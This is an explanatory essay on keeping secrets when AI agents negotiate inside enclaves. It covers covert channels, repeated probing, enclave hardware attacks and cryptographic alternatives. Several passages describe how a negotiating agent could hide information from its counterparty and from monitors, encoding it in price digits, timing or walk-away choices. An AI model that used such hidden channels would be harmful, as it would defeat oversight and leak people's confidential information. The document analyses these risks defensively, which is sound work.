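An output that can take N different values carries at most log₂ N bits of information. The table applies this to several things the manufacturer might observe. If he rents the machine, he can see the times, messages and network calls, even if he can't decrypt the messages.

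| Output | Possible values | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Deal or no deal | 2 | 1 bit |
| Price in steps of $500,000, up to $10 million | 20 | About 4 bits |
| Price in whole dollars, up to $10 million | 10 million | About 23 bits |
| Price in cents, up to $10 million | 1 billion | About 30 bits |
| The second in which a one-hour session ends | 3,600 | About 12 bits |
| Number of messages, up to 100 | 100 | About 7 bits |
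| 1,000 network calls, each to one of two addresses | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1,000 bits |

If the agent can vary the price in cents, the finishing time and the number of messages independently, their capacities add up, and together they could carry nearly 50 bits. Interference from other programs makes timing less reliable, but Lampson points out that a suitable code still gets the message through, however small the effect, though perhaps very slowly. The capacities limit only the average amount revealed, so a single unlikely result can reveal more, as when one "yes" picked out the seller's minimum from ten possibilities.

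### Confining the agent

Lampson proposed that a confined program keep no memory from one call to the next, and that any program it calls be either trusted or confined as well. He also proposed that the customer decide what goes into the remaining channels. For example, the customer sets the amount of the bill, as in a purchase order, and the service can refuse the job. The chemist would similarly fix a price before the manufacturer's agent read her notes, and the agent could only accept or refuse. Its answer would carry only one bit, but the two sides could no longer bargain. If she asked for too much, she would lose a sale that a counteroffer might have saved.

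*Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) confines untrusted programs inside enclaves, where a trusted layer called a sandbox separates them from the rest of the machine. A program can use files and the network while it starts up, but once it receives confidential data, it loses all contact with the operating system and can use only files held in the enclave's memory. The sandbox pads or cuts the output to a length that depends only on the length of the input. Afterwards, it destroys the program or resets it to its state before it received the data. In tests on four applications, including an email filter and a translator, processing took 27% to 419% longer. These figures rest partly on emulation because some of the hardware features the system needs weren't yet available.

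Ryoan doesn't close every channel. Hunt and colleagues calculate that a program that can finish at any of eight set times can leak three bits. A single fixed finishing time would leak nothing, but they left this to future work, partly because an enclave can't easily control its timing without help from the operating system. Their work also doesn't cover hardware channels. A program that can make random choices can leak a different bit of its input on each run until it has leaked the whole input, so Ryoan gives a program only one chance to process each input. The same precaution makes sense for negotiating agents, whose language models also make random choices.

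Hunt and colleagues designed Ryoan for a user who sends data to a service and receives the answer herself, so the service's owner needn't learn anything. In a negotiation, the manufacturer writes his agent's instructions and must also receive the result, so no sandbox can eliminate the leak. The secret reactor simulation he wanted to bring can also leak information, because a list of approved functions stops it from sending the chemist's notes anywhere, but its output still influences what his agent offers.

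### Repeated probing

One bit matters little if there is only one session. But suppose the manufacturer's engineers have listed a million possible recipes. He tells his agent to accept only if the chemist's recipe is in the first half of the list, and he learns from the result which half it is in. In the next session he tests half of the remaining recipes. Twenty sessions are enough to single out one recipe in a million, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The agents forget everything after each session, but he writes down the results. Unlike a rollback, this requires no tampering, because the chemist consents to every session.

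Probing is riskier for the buyer if an acceptance is binding, because a "yes" then obliges him to buy. If each question has even odds, he will on average have bought the process by the second session, and his chance of getting through all twenty without buying is about one in a million. He could instead ask whether the catalyst is number 417, which is unlikely to oblige him to buy, but then each refusal rules out only one candidate.

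Probing carries little risk if the principals still have to sign any deal their agents recommend, or if the program reveals which agent walked away. In the second case, the manufacturer's agent can make an absurdly low offer when the answer is yes, so that the chemist's agent leaves, and leave first when the answer is no. The manufacturer then learns the answer from which agent left.

Questions that seem harmless can reveal a secret when combined. In an example from Mardziel and colleagues, a buyer asks whether a secret number from 1 to 10 is at most 5, and then whether it is at least 5. Each answer alone leaves at least four possibilities, but if both answers are yes, the number is 5. They propose that the owner of the secret estimate what the other side already believes and work out what it would believe after each possible answer. The owner refuses the question if any possible answer would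 raise the probability the other side assigns to any value above a limit the owner has set.

A negotiator deciding whether to answer a question about her secret has to consider every possible answer, not only the true one. Suppose the secret is a digit from 0 to 9, she wants the other side to have at most a one-in-five chance of guessing it, and the question is whether the digit is at least 7. "No" would leave seven candidates, which is acceptable, but "yes" would leave only three, which is too few. If she refused only when the true answer was yes, her refusal would reveal that answer, so she has to refuse in either case.

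The chemist would have difficulty applying this rule. Mardziel and colleagues note that census data gives good estimates of what strangers know about someone's birthday or income, but there is no census of what a manufacturer's laboratory suspects about catalysts. They also assume that the parties don't collude or communicate outside the protocol. And the chemist can't see the questions, because they are in the other agent's instructions. The enclave could check them for her, but it would have to keep records of the earlier sessions, which the program is supposed to delete.

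### What the defences cost

Coarse prices are probably the simplest defence. If the program allows only multiples of $500,000, a price can carry about 4 bits of information instead of 23, and using those bits to leak a secret becomes expensive. Encoding a catalyst's identity in the last three digits of a price costs the manufacturer less than $1,000, whereas raising the price by one step costs it $500,000. The chemist could still sell for $6 million, which is a permitted price. But a process worth $2.1 million to its owner and $2.4 million to a buyer couldn't be sold, because no permitted price lies between the two.

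To close the timing channel, the program can announce every result at a fixed time, such as noon the next day, and add dummy messages so that all sessions look alike from outside. The principals pay for the extra computing, and agents that need more time than the rules allow lose the deal. Steven Lipner replied to Lampson in 1975 that closing covert channels seemed to carry an unreasonable performance penalty, according to lecture slides from Purdue University. The penalty may be unreasonable for a computer that has to serve many people quickly, but someone selling a $10 million process can wait a day for the result.

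The chemist can limit repeated probing by allowing each buyer one session per secret. But the manufacturer may then send a subsidiary or a friendly firm, so she would have to find out who is behind each buyer. She can avoid this problem by limiting the total number of sessions. If she allows five, their yes-or-no results can't distinguish more than 32 possibilities, even if all five buyers share what they learn. But she can then approach only five buyers, and she can't retry a deal that fails because an agent made a mistake.

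Entry fees have to be high to deter a determined buyer. If a process is worth $10 million, the fee would have to be $500,000 per session for twenty sessions to cost as much. If only one process in ten suits the manufacturer, he would pay for nine failed sessions on average before finding one that does. Those fees would total $4.5 million, more than the $4 million he gains from the purchase, so an honest buyer would stay away. If the fees go to the sellers, some of them will hold sessions with nothing to sell.

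The two sides can also use agents that both have inspected, or that a neutral party supplies, and give them only a budget and some plant data in a standard form. The manufacturer then can't tell his agent to accept only certain catalysts, though he can still describe an imaginary plant that would work with only those catalysts. He also can't use his own simulation or bargaining strategy. Schlegel and Sun suggest that copies of a language model could check each other's reasoning for leaks. This might catch an agent that spells out its plan, but it is unlikely to catch information hidden in a few scrambled digits of a plausible price.

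Finally, the program can add noise by cancelling some agreed deals at random, so that "no deal" doesn't always mean the agents failed to agree. Suppose the manufacturer thinks there is an even chance that the recipe has the property he is asking about. If the program cancels one agreement in ten, he can still be 91% sure after "no deal" that the recipe lacks it. Cancelling half lowers this to 67%, but it also loses, on average, $4 million of the $8 million that the chemist's sale would create. The manufacturer can also repeat the session, and after three failures he is 89% sure, even with half of agreements cancelled.

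Differential privacy, the best-known mathematical standard for adding noise to published results, doesn't solve this problem. Under it, replacing any one record in a database can change the probability of each result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. This works well for the average blood pressure of 100,000 patients, because no single patient affects the average much. But the chemist's process is the only record here, and the result is supposed to depend on it.

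Under differential privacy with ε = 0.1, a program that sold a good process 90% of the time would have to sell a worthless one about 89% of the time, and no manufacturer would send an agent to such a session. With ε at about 3, the program could sell a good process 95% of the time and a worthless one 5% of the time. But "no deal" would then be 19 times as likely for the worthless process as for the good one, so the noise would hide very little. Differential privacy would be more useful to an operator who wanted to publish the share of failed talks across thousands of sessions, because no single negotiation would change that figure much.

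## How far can the hardware be trusted?

The output rule, the deletion routine and the price limits are code, so they protect the chemist only if the hardware runs that code unchanged and hides its memory from everyone outside. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published at least ten attacks on enclave hardware that violate one or both of these conditions. Several also let an attacker forge attestation reports, which are the chemist's only evidence of which program she is dealing with.

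### Whom the chemist has to trust

Four groups of people are in a position to undermine an enclave:

- **The chip maker** designs the encryption and signs the certificates behind every attestation report, so it could vouch for an enclave that doesn't exist. A session that uses a protected GPU usually depends on two chip makers.
- **The firmware's programmers** write the closed-source code that starts the enclave, and a mistake of theirs affects every machine that runs it.
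- **The host** decides when the enclave runs and which memory it gets.
- **Anyone who can touch the machine** might attach something to it. This includes technicians, delivery firms and the previous owner of a second-hand server.

According to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025), enclaves are appealing because they separate the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it. This works well for a hospital that rents a cloud server, because the cloud company has little to gain from reading patients' records and could lose its business by doing so. In a negotiation, somebody wants one particular secret and knows which session contains it. The manufacturer can buy the process for $6 million, so he would profit from stealing it if he could bribe a technician for less than that, and he wouldn't need to bribe anyone if he ran the machine himself.

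*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) points out that server enclaves are meant for data centers, where the operator provides physical security. Yet many applications use them to avoid trusting the operator. In some blockchain networks, anyone can add a machine from anywhere if it passes attestation.

### What researchers have broken

| Attack | Chips | Access needed | What failed | What an attacker gained |
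|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, October 2025 | Intel, older memory | Physical | Confidentiality | The key behind attestation reports |
| Battering RAM, October 2025 | Intel and AMD, older memory | Physical | Integrity | Power to corrupt or replay protected memory |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel and AMD, current memory | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Confidentiality | Attestation keys on Intel, other signing keys on AMD |
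| StackWarp, January 2026 | AMD | Host software | Integrity | Power to run code inside the enclave |
| TDXRay, May 2026 | Intel | Host software | Confidentiality, through a side channel | The text that users send to a language model |
| Fabricked, 2026 | AMD | Host software | Confidentiality, integrity and attestation | Memory contents and forged reports |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel and AMD | Brief physical access, plus host software | Freshness of memory | On Intel, control of the enclave and forged reports |
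| Skyfall, November 2026 | AMD | Host software | Confidentiality | Data inside the enclave |
| Mior, November 2026 | AMD | Host software and the machine's start-up firmware | Confidentiality, integrity and attestation | Power to read and change memory, and forged reports |

The physical attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module. It handles only ciphertext, but chip makers weakened the encryption when they moved enclaves from PCs to servers. According to Chuang and colleagues, they did this to encrypt up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. On the server chips, the same data at the same memory address always produces the same ciphertext, and the processor can't check whether the data it reads is current.

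The first weakness lets an observer recognise repeated values and work out what they stand for. WireTap used it to extract an attestation key with equipment that cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Battering RAM interferes with memory instead of watching it. The device behaves normally during the machine's start-up checks and later redirects protected memory to places the attacker controls, The Hacker News (2025) reported. KU Leuven, whose researchers built it with colleagues in Birmingham, puts the cost of the parts at under 50 euros.

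Both attacks worked on an older type of memory, so a careful principal could have avoided them by insisting on a newer server. Within the month, Chuang and colleagues showed in TEE.fail that newer servers were vulnerable too. Earlier work had estimated that observing a server's memory traffic cost about $170,000, and some operators had argued that only a well-equipped laboratory could do it. Chuang and colleagues did it on current memory for under $1,000, using second-hand equipment within a hobbyist's reach. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's attestation service rated as fully up to date. They also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server chips, even though AMD had added a feature to hide the virtual machine's ciphertext from the host's software.

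They also ran GPU work without any protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting another computer's report as their own. Checking both reports therefore doesn't help the chemist if the processor's report is forged, because nothing reliable then connects the GPU to the machine she is talking to.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits the second weakness. If a write to encrypted memory is blocked, the old contents remain and still decrypt as valid data. The researchers' interposer discards selected writes, so the enclave carries on with old contents that the attacker has chosen. On Intel chips, they used this to switch a protected virtual machine into debugging mode and forge its attestation report. The chemist's software won't refuse such an enclave, because it relies on the report to check the mode. The device costs under $200 to build, and an attacker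 can install it in minutes.

Intel and AMD treat physical attacks as outside what they promise. Intel said in its notice about *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research doesn't change its position on such attacks. In an earlier notice about WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said that an integrity mode on its newer server processors gives some extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. TEE.fail is harder to fix because, as Intel told the researchers, no update can change the memory encryption on existing chips. Anyone who relies on these chips will have to keep attackers away from the machine for years.

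### Attacks that need only software

Physical security doesn't help if the host can attack through software. The most relevant attack of this kind is TDXRay, which targets conversations with a language model. Before a model can process text, a tokenizer splits the text into word fragments and looks each one up in a table in memory. The host can't read that memory, but *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) showed that the host can observe which parts of it the enclave uses. The table is public, so the sequence of lookups reveals the fragments that make up the user's prompt. The tests on Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 included credit card details and social security numbers.

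The lookups happen on the main processor before the model runs, so a protected GPU doesn't prevent the leak. In a negotiation, the chemist's notes, both sides' instructions and the agents' messages to each other all go through a tokenizer. A host who recorded the lookups could reconstruct much of the session and would still have that reconstruction after the program deleted its own copy as promised.

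The principals can remedy this leak themselves. Hornetz and colleagues built a tokenizer for Llama's full vocabulary of about 128,000 fragments. Its memory accesses look the same whatever the text is, and they found the delay acceptable. They also suggest that software inside the enclave could monitor for the unusual slowdowns that such spying causes. But any other code that handles the notes needs the same protection, including the manufacturer's secret reactor simulation. Intel excludes this type of side channel from its guarantees. AMD's *TDXRay* also describes the techniques as known and out of scope, and advises developers to write code whose timing doesn't depend on secrets.

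The AMD attacks exploit mistakes that AMD can correct. According to The Hacker News (2026), StackWarp lets a host run other code inside the enclave by interfering with how a protected program keeps track of its steps. The program running would then no longer be the one the chemist checked. Fabricked attacks the connections between parts of the chip, which AMD's security processor relies on to enforce the enclave's boundaries. Tom's Hardware reports that it needs neither physical access nor any code inside the victim's enclave. *BREAKFAST* (2026) presents a second attack of this type and argues that the two point to a systemic weakness.

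Even a good fix can arrive late. According to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*, AMD's own fixes for Mior and Skyfall are dated August 12, 2026. The attacks became public in November, and AMD planned to give server makers the necessary updates in November for Skyfall and December for Mior. Refusing machines with old firmware protects the chemist only once the new firmware exists and her software is set to require it. If her secret can wait a few months, she might do better to delay the negotiation.

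Mistakes in the software around the enclave can be just as damaging. Trail of Bits audited the system that WhatsApp uses to run AI on private messages and found several flaws that compromised its privacy, which Meta fixed before launch. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) attributes such flaws to inputs that the measurement doesn't cover and checks that the developers left out. The audit is some evidence that careful review works, but Meta can afford a team of specialists for a program that serves a vast number of people. Two firms that negotiate once would have to share the cost of a review or use a standard program that others have already paid to examine.

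### Why a stolen attestation key is worse than a leaked session

If an attacker reads the memory of one session, one chemist loses one secret. With a stolen attestation key, he no longer needs an enclave. The manufacturer could then do the following:

1. He runs an altered negotiating program on an ordinary server, where it saves everything it receives.
2. He writes a report that contains the measurement of the honest program, the chemist's random number and his own server's public key, and signs it with the stolen key.
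3. Her software checks the report and finds everything in order, so she sends her notes.
4. The talks fail. His server sends her a signed receipt for the deletion of a session that he has in fact kept.

All her evidence for the deletion came from attestation, so it is now worthless. The WireTap researchers told The Hacker News that a stolen attestation key lets any hacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" (SGX is one of Intel's enclave designs). The key can come from a different machine than the one she expected to use. The manufacturer could buy a suitable server, take it apart in his own workshop, and use its key to impersonate an enclave elsewhere. The chip maker can revoke a key it knows is stolen, but if the thief uses the key sparingly, nobody may have a reason to investigate.

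A stolen signing key doesn't by itself decrypt finished sessions, because those sessions used other keys for encryption. Some systems lack this protection. Chuang and colleagues attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose machines all keep a copy of one master key inside their enclaves. They extracted a private key from one machine's enclave, which let them obtain the master key and, with it, the entire network's confidential data.

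An attacker may also get the chemist's notes without forging a report. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, a protocol that adds attestation to an ordinary encrypted connection. An attacker can divert the connection so that the user checks a genuine enclave but encrypts the data for a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw, listed as CVE-2026-33697 and rated high severity, affects Meta's system for WhatsApp and the product Contrast. The negotiating program also ties its report to a public key, so its builders shouldn't assume their version is safe until somebody has analyzed it.

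### How valuable a secret can an enclave protect?

The main theorem of Stephenson and colleagues applies only to secrets below a certain value, because they expect real enclaves to fail sometimes. They calculate how much a secret can be worth before the companies that run the enclaves would profit from stealing it.

Suppose the chemist divides her secret, worth ω, among several providers, so that any k of them can put it together and a smaller group learns nothing. If k providers collude, each gets ω/k. Let q be the probability that somebody catches them, in which case each pays a penalty C and gains nothing. Stealing doesn't pay if

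(1 − q) × ω/k ≤ q × C

or, rearranged,

ω ≤ k × q/(1 − q) × C

(The paper's main text misprints the first condition, using pᵏ for the probability of detection, which would make a larger conspiracy harder to detect. The appendix defines the probability properly.)

For the value of q, they start with the probability p that someone detects a breach at a single provider, and assume

q = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^γ)

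If γ is 1, each breach is as easy to detect as it would be alone. If γ is 2, a conspiracy of three is as easy to detect as nine separate breaches, because conspirators have to communicate and one of them may reveal the plan. With p = 0.5%, k = 3 and γ = 2, q is 1 − 0.995⁹, or about 4.4%.

The penalty is the value of the business that a dishonest provider would lose. Stephenson and colleagues take a forecast of $15 billion in annual revenue for enclave services, assume a 25% profit margin, and divide the annual profit by a discount rate of 10%, which gives $37.5 billion. Shared among five providers, that is $7.5 billion each. The limit on the secret's value is then about $1.03 billion. They call their assumptions "somewhat ad hoc", and changing them makes a great difference:

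| Case | k | q | C | Limit on the secret's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five providers, conspiracies conspicuous (γ = 2) | 3 | 4.4% | $7.5 billion | About $1.03 billion |
| The same, but each breach detected independently (γ = 1) | 3 | 1.5% | $7.5 billion | About $340 million |
| As in the first case, but with p ten times lower | 3 | 0.45% | $7.5 billion | About $100 million |
| One large provider | 1 | 0.5% | $7.5 billion | About $38 million |
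| One small operator | 1 | 0.5% | $1 million | About $5,000 |

The chemist's process is worth $10 million, which is well below the first four limits but 2,000 times the last one, for the small operator. In the model, a seller whose secret is worth more than the enclave can protect discloses only the part it can protect. With the small operator, the chemist would disclose only a two-thousandth of her process, which probably wouldn't interest anyone.

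The first three rows are harder to achieve than they look. A language model has to read the whole process to judge it. If the pieces of the secret are combined in one enclave for the bargaining, anyone who breaks that enclave gets the whole secret, so k is 1. Keeping the secret in pieces while the agents work on it requires cryptography that is much slower than ordinary computing. The fourth row is therefore a better guide than the first to a session run today.

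The penalty may also fall on the wrong person. The formula treats a provider as a single decision-maker with $7.5 billion to lose, but the manufacturer would bribe a technician, not the company. If the technician stands to lose $1 million in wages and fines, the last row applies to him, however large his employer is. He would refuse $6 million only if the probability of catching him were at least 6/7. A large company has reasons to supervise its technicians closely, so its size still gives some protection.

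Stephenson and colleagues expect some chance of detection because tampering may damage the chip's internal code or leave an entry in the machine's logs. An interposer sits outside the chip and need not do either. KU Leuven says that maintenance staff could carry out Battering RAM without leaving any trace. Earlier devices for current memory had to slow it down, which made them easier to notice, but DDRop runs at the memory's full speed. If neither the hardware nor a person reveals an intrusion, the probability of detection, q, is zero and so is the limit, whatever the penalty. But a colleague may see the technician open the server, or the data center's cameras may record it. The probability of detection then depends on how well the company guards its building, and 0.5% could be far too high or far too low.

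The calculation also covers only a one-time breach. An operator who runs 200 sessions for secrets like the chemist's handles $2 billion of other people's information, and someone with a stolen attestation key could collect it session by session. The limit should therefore be compared with the total value an attacker could take before anyone noticed, which may be much more than $10 million.

### What the defences can do

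The obvious response to the physical attacks is to check that the machine is somewhere safe. Before most of these attacks appeared, Stephenson and colleagues recommended "proof of cloud", evidence that a machine is in a cloud company's data center. Chuang and colleagues, who disclosed TEE.fail, report that operators of enclave networks have been adopting such checks since the disclosure. A stricter check accepts only processors on a list of individual processors in secure buildings. Intel suggests supporting this by having a platform's owner identify, during attestation, which machines' certificates it holds.

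Such a list would stop the manufacturer from using a key he had extracted from a second-hand server, because that server wouldn't be on it. It wouldn't stop a technician who extracted a key from a listed machine, or prevent attacks through the host's software. The chemist would also have to trust the cloud company again, which the enclave was supposed to make unnecessary. Still, a thief would have to get past both the company's guards and the chip's encryption.

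Splitting the secret protects it before and after the bargaining. A simple method hides a decryption key as the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Each of five providers gets one point on the curve. Any three points determine the parabola and therefore the key, while two points leave every height possible. If the chemist stores her notes this way until both agents are ready, the complete secret exists in one place only during the session. An attacker then has less time to target that machine, especially if the program picks the machine at random just before the session starts.

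The providers should use chips from different makers, because a single flaw might otherwise compromise all five enclaves, or a single stolen key might let one attacker pose as several providers. This helps only partly, because Intel and AMD both use deterministic memory encryption that lacks freshness, so TEE.fail and DDRop each affected both companies. Using two makers is safer than using one if an attacker must break both an Intel enclave and an AMD enclave to get the secret, but it gives him two chances if breaking either the processor or the GPU is enough.

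The Secret network showed the value of using fresh encryption keys for every session, which limits the damage from a single leak. Fresh attestation keys help less, because an attacker who extracts the key that certifies a machine's attestation keys, as Chuang and colleagues did, can issue new ones at will. Only the chip maker can stop this, by revoking the machine's certificate.

The principals can also reduce the temptation to break in through their choice of host. Suppose the chemist, not the manufacturer, rents the machine. If she breaks into the enclave, she learns about his plant and that he would pay $7 million, which might raise her price by another $1 million. A manufacturer who breaks in gains $6 million, so it makes sense for the side with the more valuable secret to choose the host. But this holds only if the money moves through a bank or an ordinary contract. With a smart contract,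 she could steal the signing key and take the manufacturer's deposit, so he would have good reason to object to her machine. The best compromise is probably a cloud company that neither side controls, using a processor from a list that both accept.

### Is this good enough?

Digital-rights groups have questioned whether enclaves deserve the trust that technology companies ask for. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, discusses messaging apps that send private messages to AI models on company servers. End-to-end encryption helps give users a mathematical guarantee that the company can't read their messages. Portnoy and Klosowski doubt that an enclave on a company's server really solves the problem of keeping messages private when AI processes them, though they are less concerned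 about AI that runs on the user's own device.

The ACLU, an American civil liberties organization, points out that a service relying on enclaves needs confidentiality, unaltered code and attestation all at once, so the failure of any one of them is enough to lose the user's trust. In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, dkg, who also wrote the ACLU piece, says that confidential cloud computing has "shaky foundations", especially against an adversary as powerful as the company that operates it. Researchers writing in Tech Policy Press concluded that enclaves can't provide the strict confidentiality of end-to-end encryption.

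Defenders of enclaves can answer that the enclave is only one layer of protection. Barczentewicz, in *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat*, praises a service that combines an enclave with processing that keeps no records, anonymous routing of requests and partly public evidence of what the software does. Anonymous routing makes it harder for an insider to find a particular person's messages. It protects a negotiation less, because the manufacturer already knows when his agent is meeting the chemist's and can tell an accomplice which session to attack.

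The better reply is that the chemist has no safer alternative of the same kind. Someone who wants an AI summary of his messages can run a small model on his phone or do without the summary. The chemist can't keep everything on her own device, because both parties' secrets have to be brought together somewhere, and if that is on one party's machine, the other has to trust them. For her, an enclave in a well-guarded data center only has to be safer than handing over her notebook, even if it is less secure than end-to-end encryption. With most buyers it is safer, because they would have to commit a deliberate and probably criminal act to learn what they could simply have read in the notebook.

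This reply is weakest against the critics' strongest case, in which the operator is the adversary. If the manufacturer owns the server, he can take as long as he likes to attack it, nobody will report him, and the equipment costs less than $1,000. The chemist should then assume that he can read whatever she sends.

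## Could cryptography replace the trusted hardware?

An enclave has to decrypt the chemist's notes inside a chip to work on them, so she has to trust that the chip keeps everyone else out. Existing cryptographic methods would let the manufacturer check facts about her process, or even bargain over it, while the notes stay readable only on her own machine. She would then rely on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, instead of on a chip maker.

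### Proving that the process works

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The chemist could encrypt her recipe and prove that it gives a yield above 90% in a reactor simulation that both sides accept. The manufacturer checks the proof on his own computer and never sees the recipe.

The proof covers only the calculation. A reaction can work in a simulation and fail in a real tank, so the manufacturer may prefer evidence from a testing laboratory. *DECO* (2019) describes how users can prove that data came from a particular website, and prove statements about the data without revealing it. If the laboratory posts its report to the chemist's private account on its website, she could prove that the reported yield exceeds 90% and keep the rest secret. This needs no trusted hardware and no changes to the website, but the manufacturer has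 to trust the laboratory, and the proof doesn't show that the tested sample came from the recipe she is selling.

Stephenson and colleagues doubt that such proofs can replace an inspection, because a buyer may not know what to ask. In their example, someone who wants a forklift gets proof that an item can lift 10,000 pounds and uses little gasoline. He buys it and finds that it is an elephant that needs 40 gallons of water a day, which he never thought to ask about. The manufacturer might similarly get proof of a 90% yield and learn after the sale that the catalyst corrodes his tanks. He would have to think of every drawback in advance, and each proof takes computing time, whereas an agent that reads the whole process can see which questions matter.

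Stephenson and colleagues also object that knowing something is possible can be valuable in itself, which is a problem for enclaves too. But every proof that protects the manufacturer from a bad purchase also reveals more about what the chemist has. They think it may be impossible to prove everything relevant without in effect revealing the process.

### Selling secrets that a program can check

The elephant problem disappears if the buyer can state everything he wants in a form that a program can check. In 2016, the Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell bought the solution to a large Sudoku puzzle this way for a tenth of a bitcoin, using what he called a zero-knowledge contingent payment:

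1. The seller encrypts the solution and publishes the encrypted file, along with a fingerprint of the key.
2. She proves in zero knowledge that the file contains a correct solution and that the key with this fingerprint opens it.
3. The buyer locks his payment in a transaction that pays her only if she publishes the key.
4. She publishes the key to collect the money, and he uses it to open the file.

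This is much like the smart-contract exchange described earlier, with a proof in place of the enclave's signature. The details are easy to get wrong. For example, Matteo Campanelli and colleagues showed in 2017 that a buyer who generates the proof system's public parameters can rig them and learn part of the solution without paying.

*Sealed-Glass Proofs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) uses an enclave to produce the proof, but assumes that the host can read the data inside it. The method relies only on the enclave's integrity and a genuine attestation. One application is a market for software flaws, in which the enclave tests a seller's attack and certifies that it works. The seller runs the enclave on her own machine, so any leak shows her only what she already knows.

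The chemist could use this to run a long simulation at close to normal speed, and a side channel such as TDXRay wouldn't hurt her. The manufacturer bears the risk instead, because the attestation key has to stay secret even in this design. A dishonest chemist who extracted the key from the machine in her own laboratory, as in TEE.fail, could certify any yield she liked. The method also can't support bargaining, because she could read the manufacturer's budget as soon as he entered it.

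### Negotiating on encrypted data

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. In one common version, the chemist splits each secret number into two random-looking shares that add up to it, keeps one and sends the other to the manufacturer, who does the same with his numbers. Each side's computer can add shared numbers on its own, but the two have to exchange messages to multiply them. A language model's computation is mostly additions and multiplications, so in principle the whole negotiation can run on shares, and the two sides combine only the shares of the final result.

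This would solve the deletion problem unusually well. If the talks fail, the chemist erases her own shares, and anything the manufacturer has copied is useless without them. She does this on her own computer, so she needs no attestation.

Many faster systems instead give the shares to two or three outside servers. She then has to trust the servers not to pool the shares, which they could do without leaving a trace. These systems also often assume that everyone follows the protocol and does nothing worse than try to infer what they can from the messages. A manufacturer who can save $6 million by cheating may not follow the protocol, and protecting against active cheating makes the computation even slower.

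Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data. The chemist encrypts her notes, the manufacturer's server runs the model on them, and the result comes out encrypted. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, point out that this avoids the constant exchange of messages and the need for servers that don't collude. They still assume an honest server, because the encryption doesn't show which program the server ran. For a negotiation, the two principals would create the key jointly, so neither could decrypt anything alone. After a failed deal, the chemist would destroy her part of the key.

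Calculations on encrypted data are slow because the server can do only a limited number of multiplications in a row on each ciphertext before it has to refresh it, an operation called bootstrapping. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, measured about 0.37 seconds per refresh on an H100. Generating one token with GPT-2 small, a tiny model from 2019, took 1,072 refreshes.

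For comparison, *Inference economics of language models* (2025) cites a top speed of about 400 tokens per second for ordinary running of Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. In tests in *SpliTEE* (2026), an enclave without a GPU took almost 83 seconds to write 800 tokens. In *Cachemir*, Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) estimated the time for homomorphic encryption by adding up measurements of the model's parts. The multi-party figure is for PUMA, which was the first such system to run a 7-billion-parameter model, according to the survey *From Models to Services* (2026).

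| How the model runs | Model | Time per token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPU service, 2024 | Llama 3 8B | 0.0025 seconds |
| Enclave on a main processor | 3 or 4 billion parameters | About 0.1 seconds |
| Homomorphic encryption, next token chosen outside it | Llama 3 8B | 97 seconds |
| Multi-party computation among three parties | 7 billion parameters | About 5 minutes |
| Homomorphic encryption, next token chosen inside it | GPT-2 small | About 9 minutes |

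Suppose the two agents write 5,000 tokens between them, perhaps eight pages. The ordinary service would need 12.5 seconds. At the speed Yu and colleagues report, nearly 40,000 times slower, the same text would take five and a half days. That is bearable for a single sale, and the GPU would cost less than $300 at $2 an hour.

Kanpak and Unat explain that the system of Yu and colleagues takes each new token from outside the encryption, so someone with the key has to decrypt the model's output at every step to choose the next token. In a negotiation, that person could read both agents' private reasoning. The principals could choose each token jointly by multi-party computation, but both would have to stay online all week. Kanpak and Unat's own system chooses the token under encryption. At its speed, generating 5,000 tokens from GPT-2 small would take a month, and GPT-2 is too weak to be trusted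 with selling a chemical process. For Llama 3 8B with only 32 tokens of context, they project 0.44 hours of bootstrapping per token, or about three months for the same 5,000 tokens.

Reading is faster than writing because the model can process many tokens at once. Fan and colleagues needed 366.4 seconds to run a 128-token prompt through Llama 3 8B on one H100, down from 1,651.9 seconds with an earlier method. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 21.6 seconds on eight workstation GPUs. *ROSETTA* (2026) combines two kinds of homomorphic encryption and computes one of the slowest steps 2.2 to 4.8 times faster than methods that use only one.

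The overhead is falling fast, but a real notebook is much longer than 128 tokens. Yu and colleagues report that the encrypted working memory for 1,024 tokens takes about 17 gigabytes, so 8,000 tokens would need more than 130 gigabytes. A model with 8 billion parameters is also small for judging an invention.

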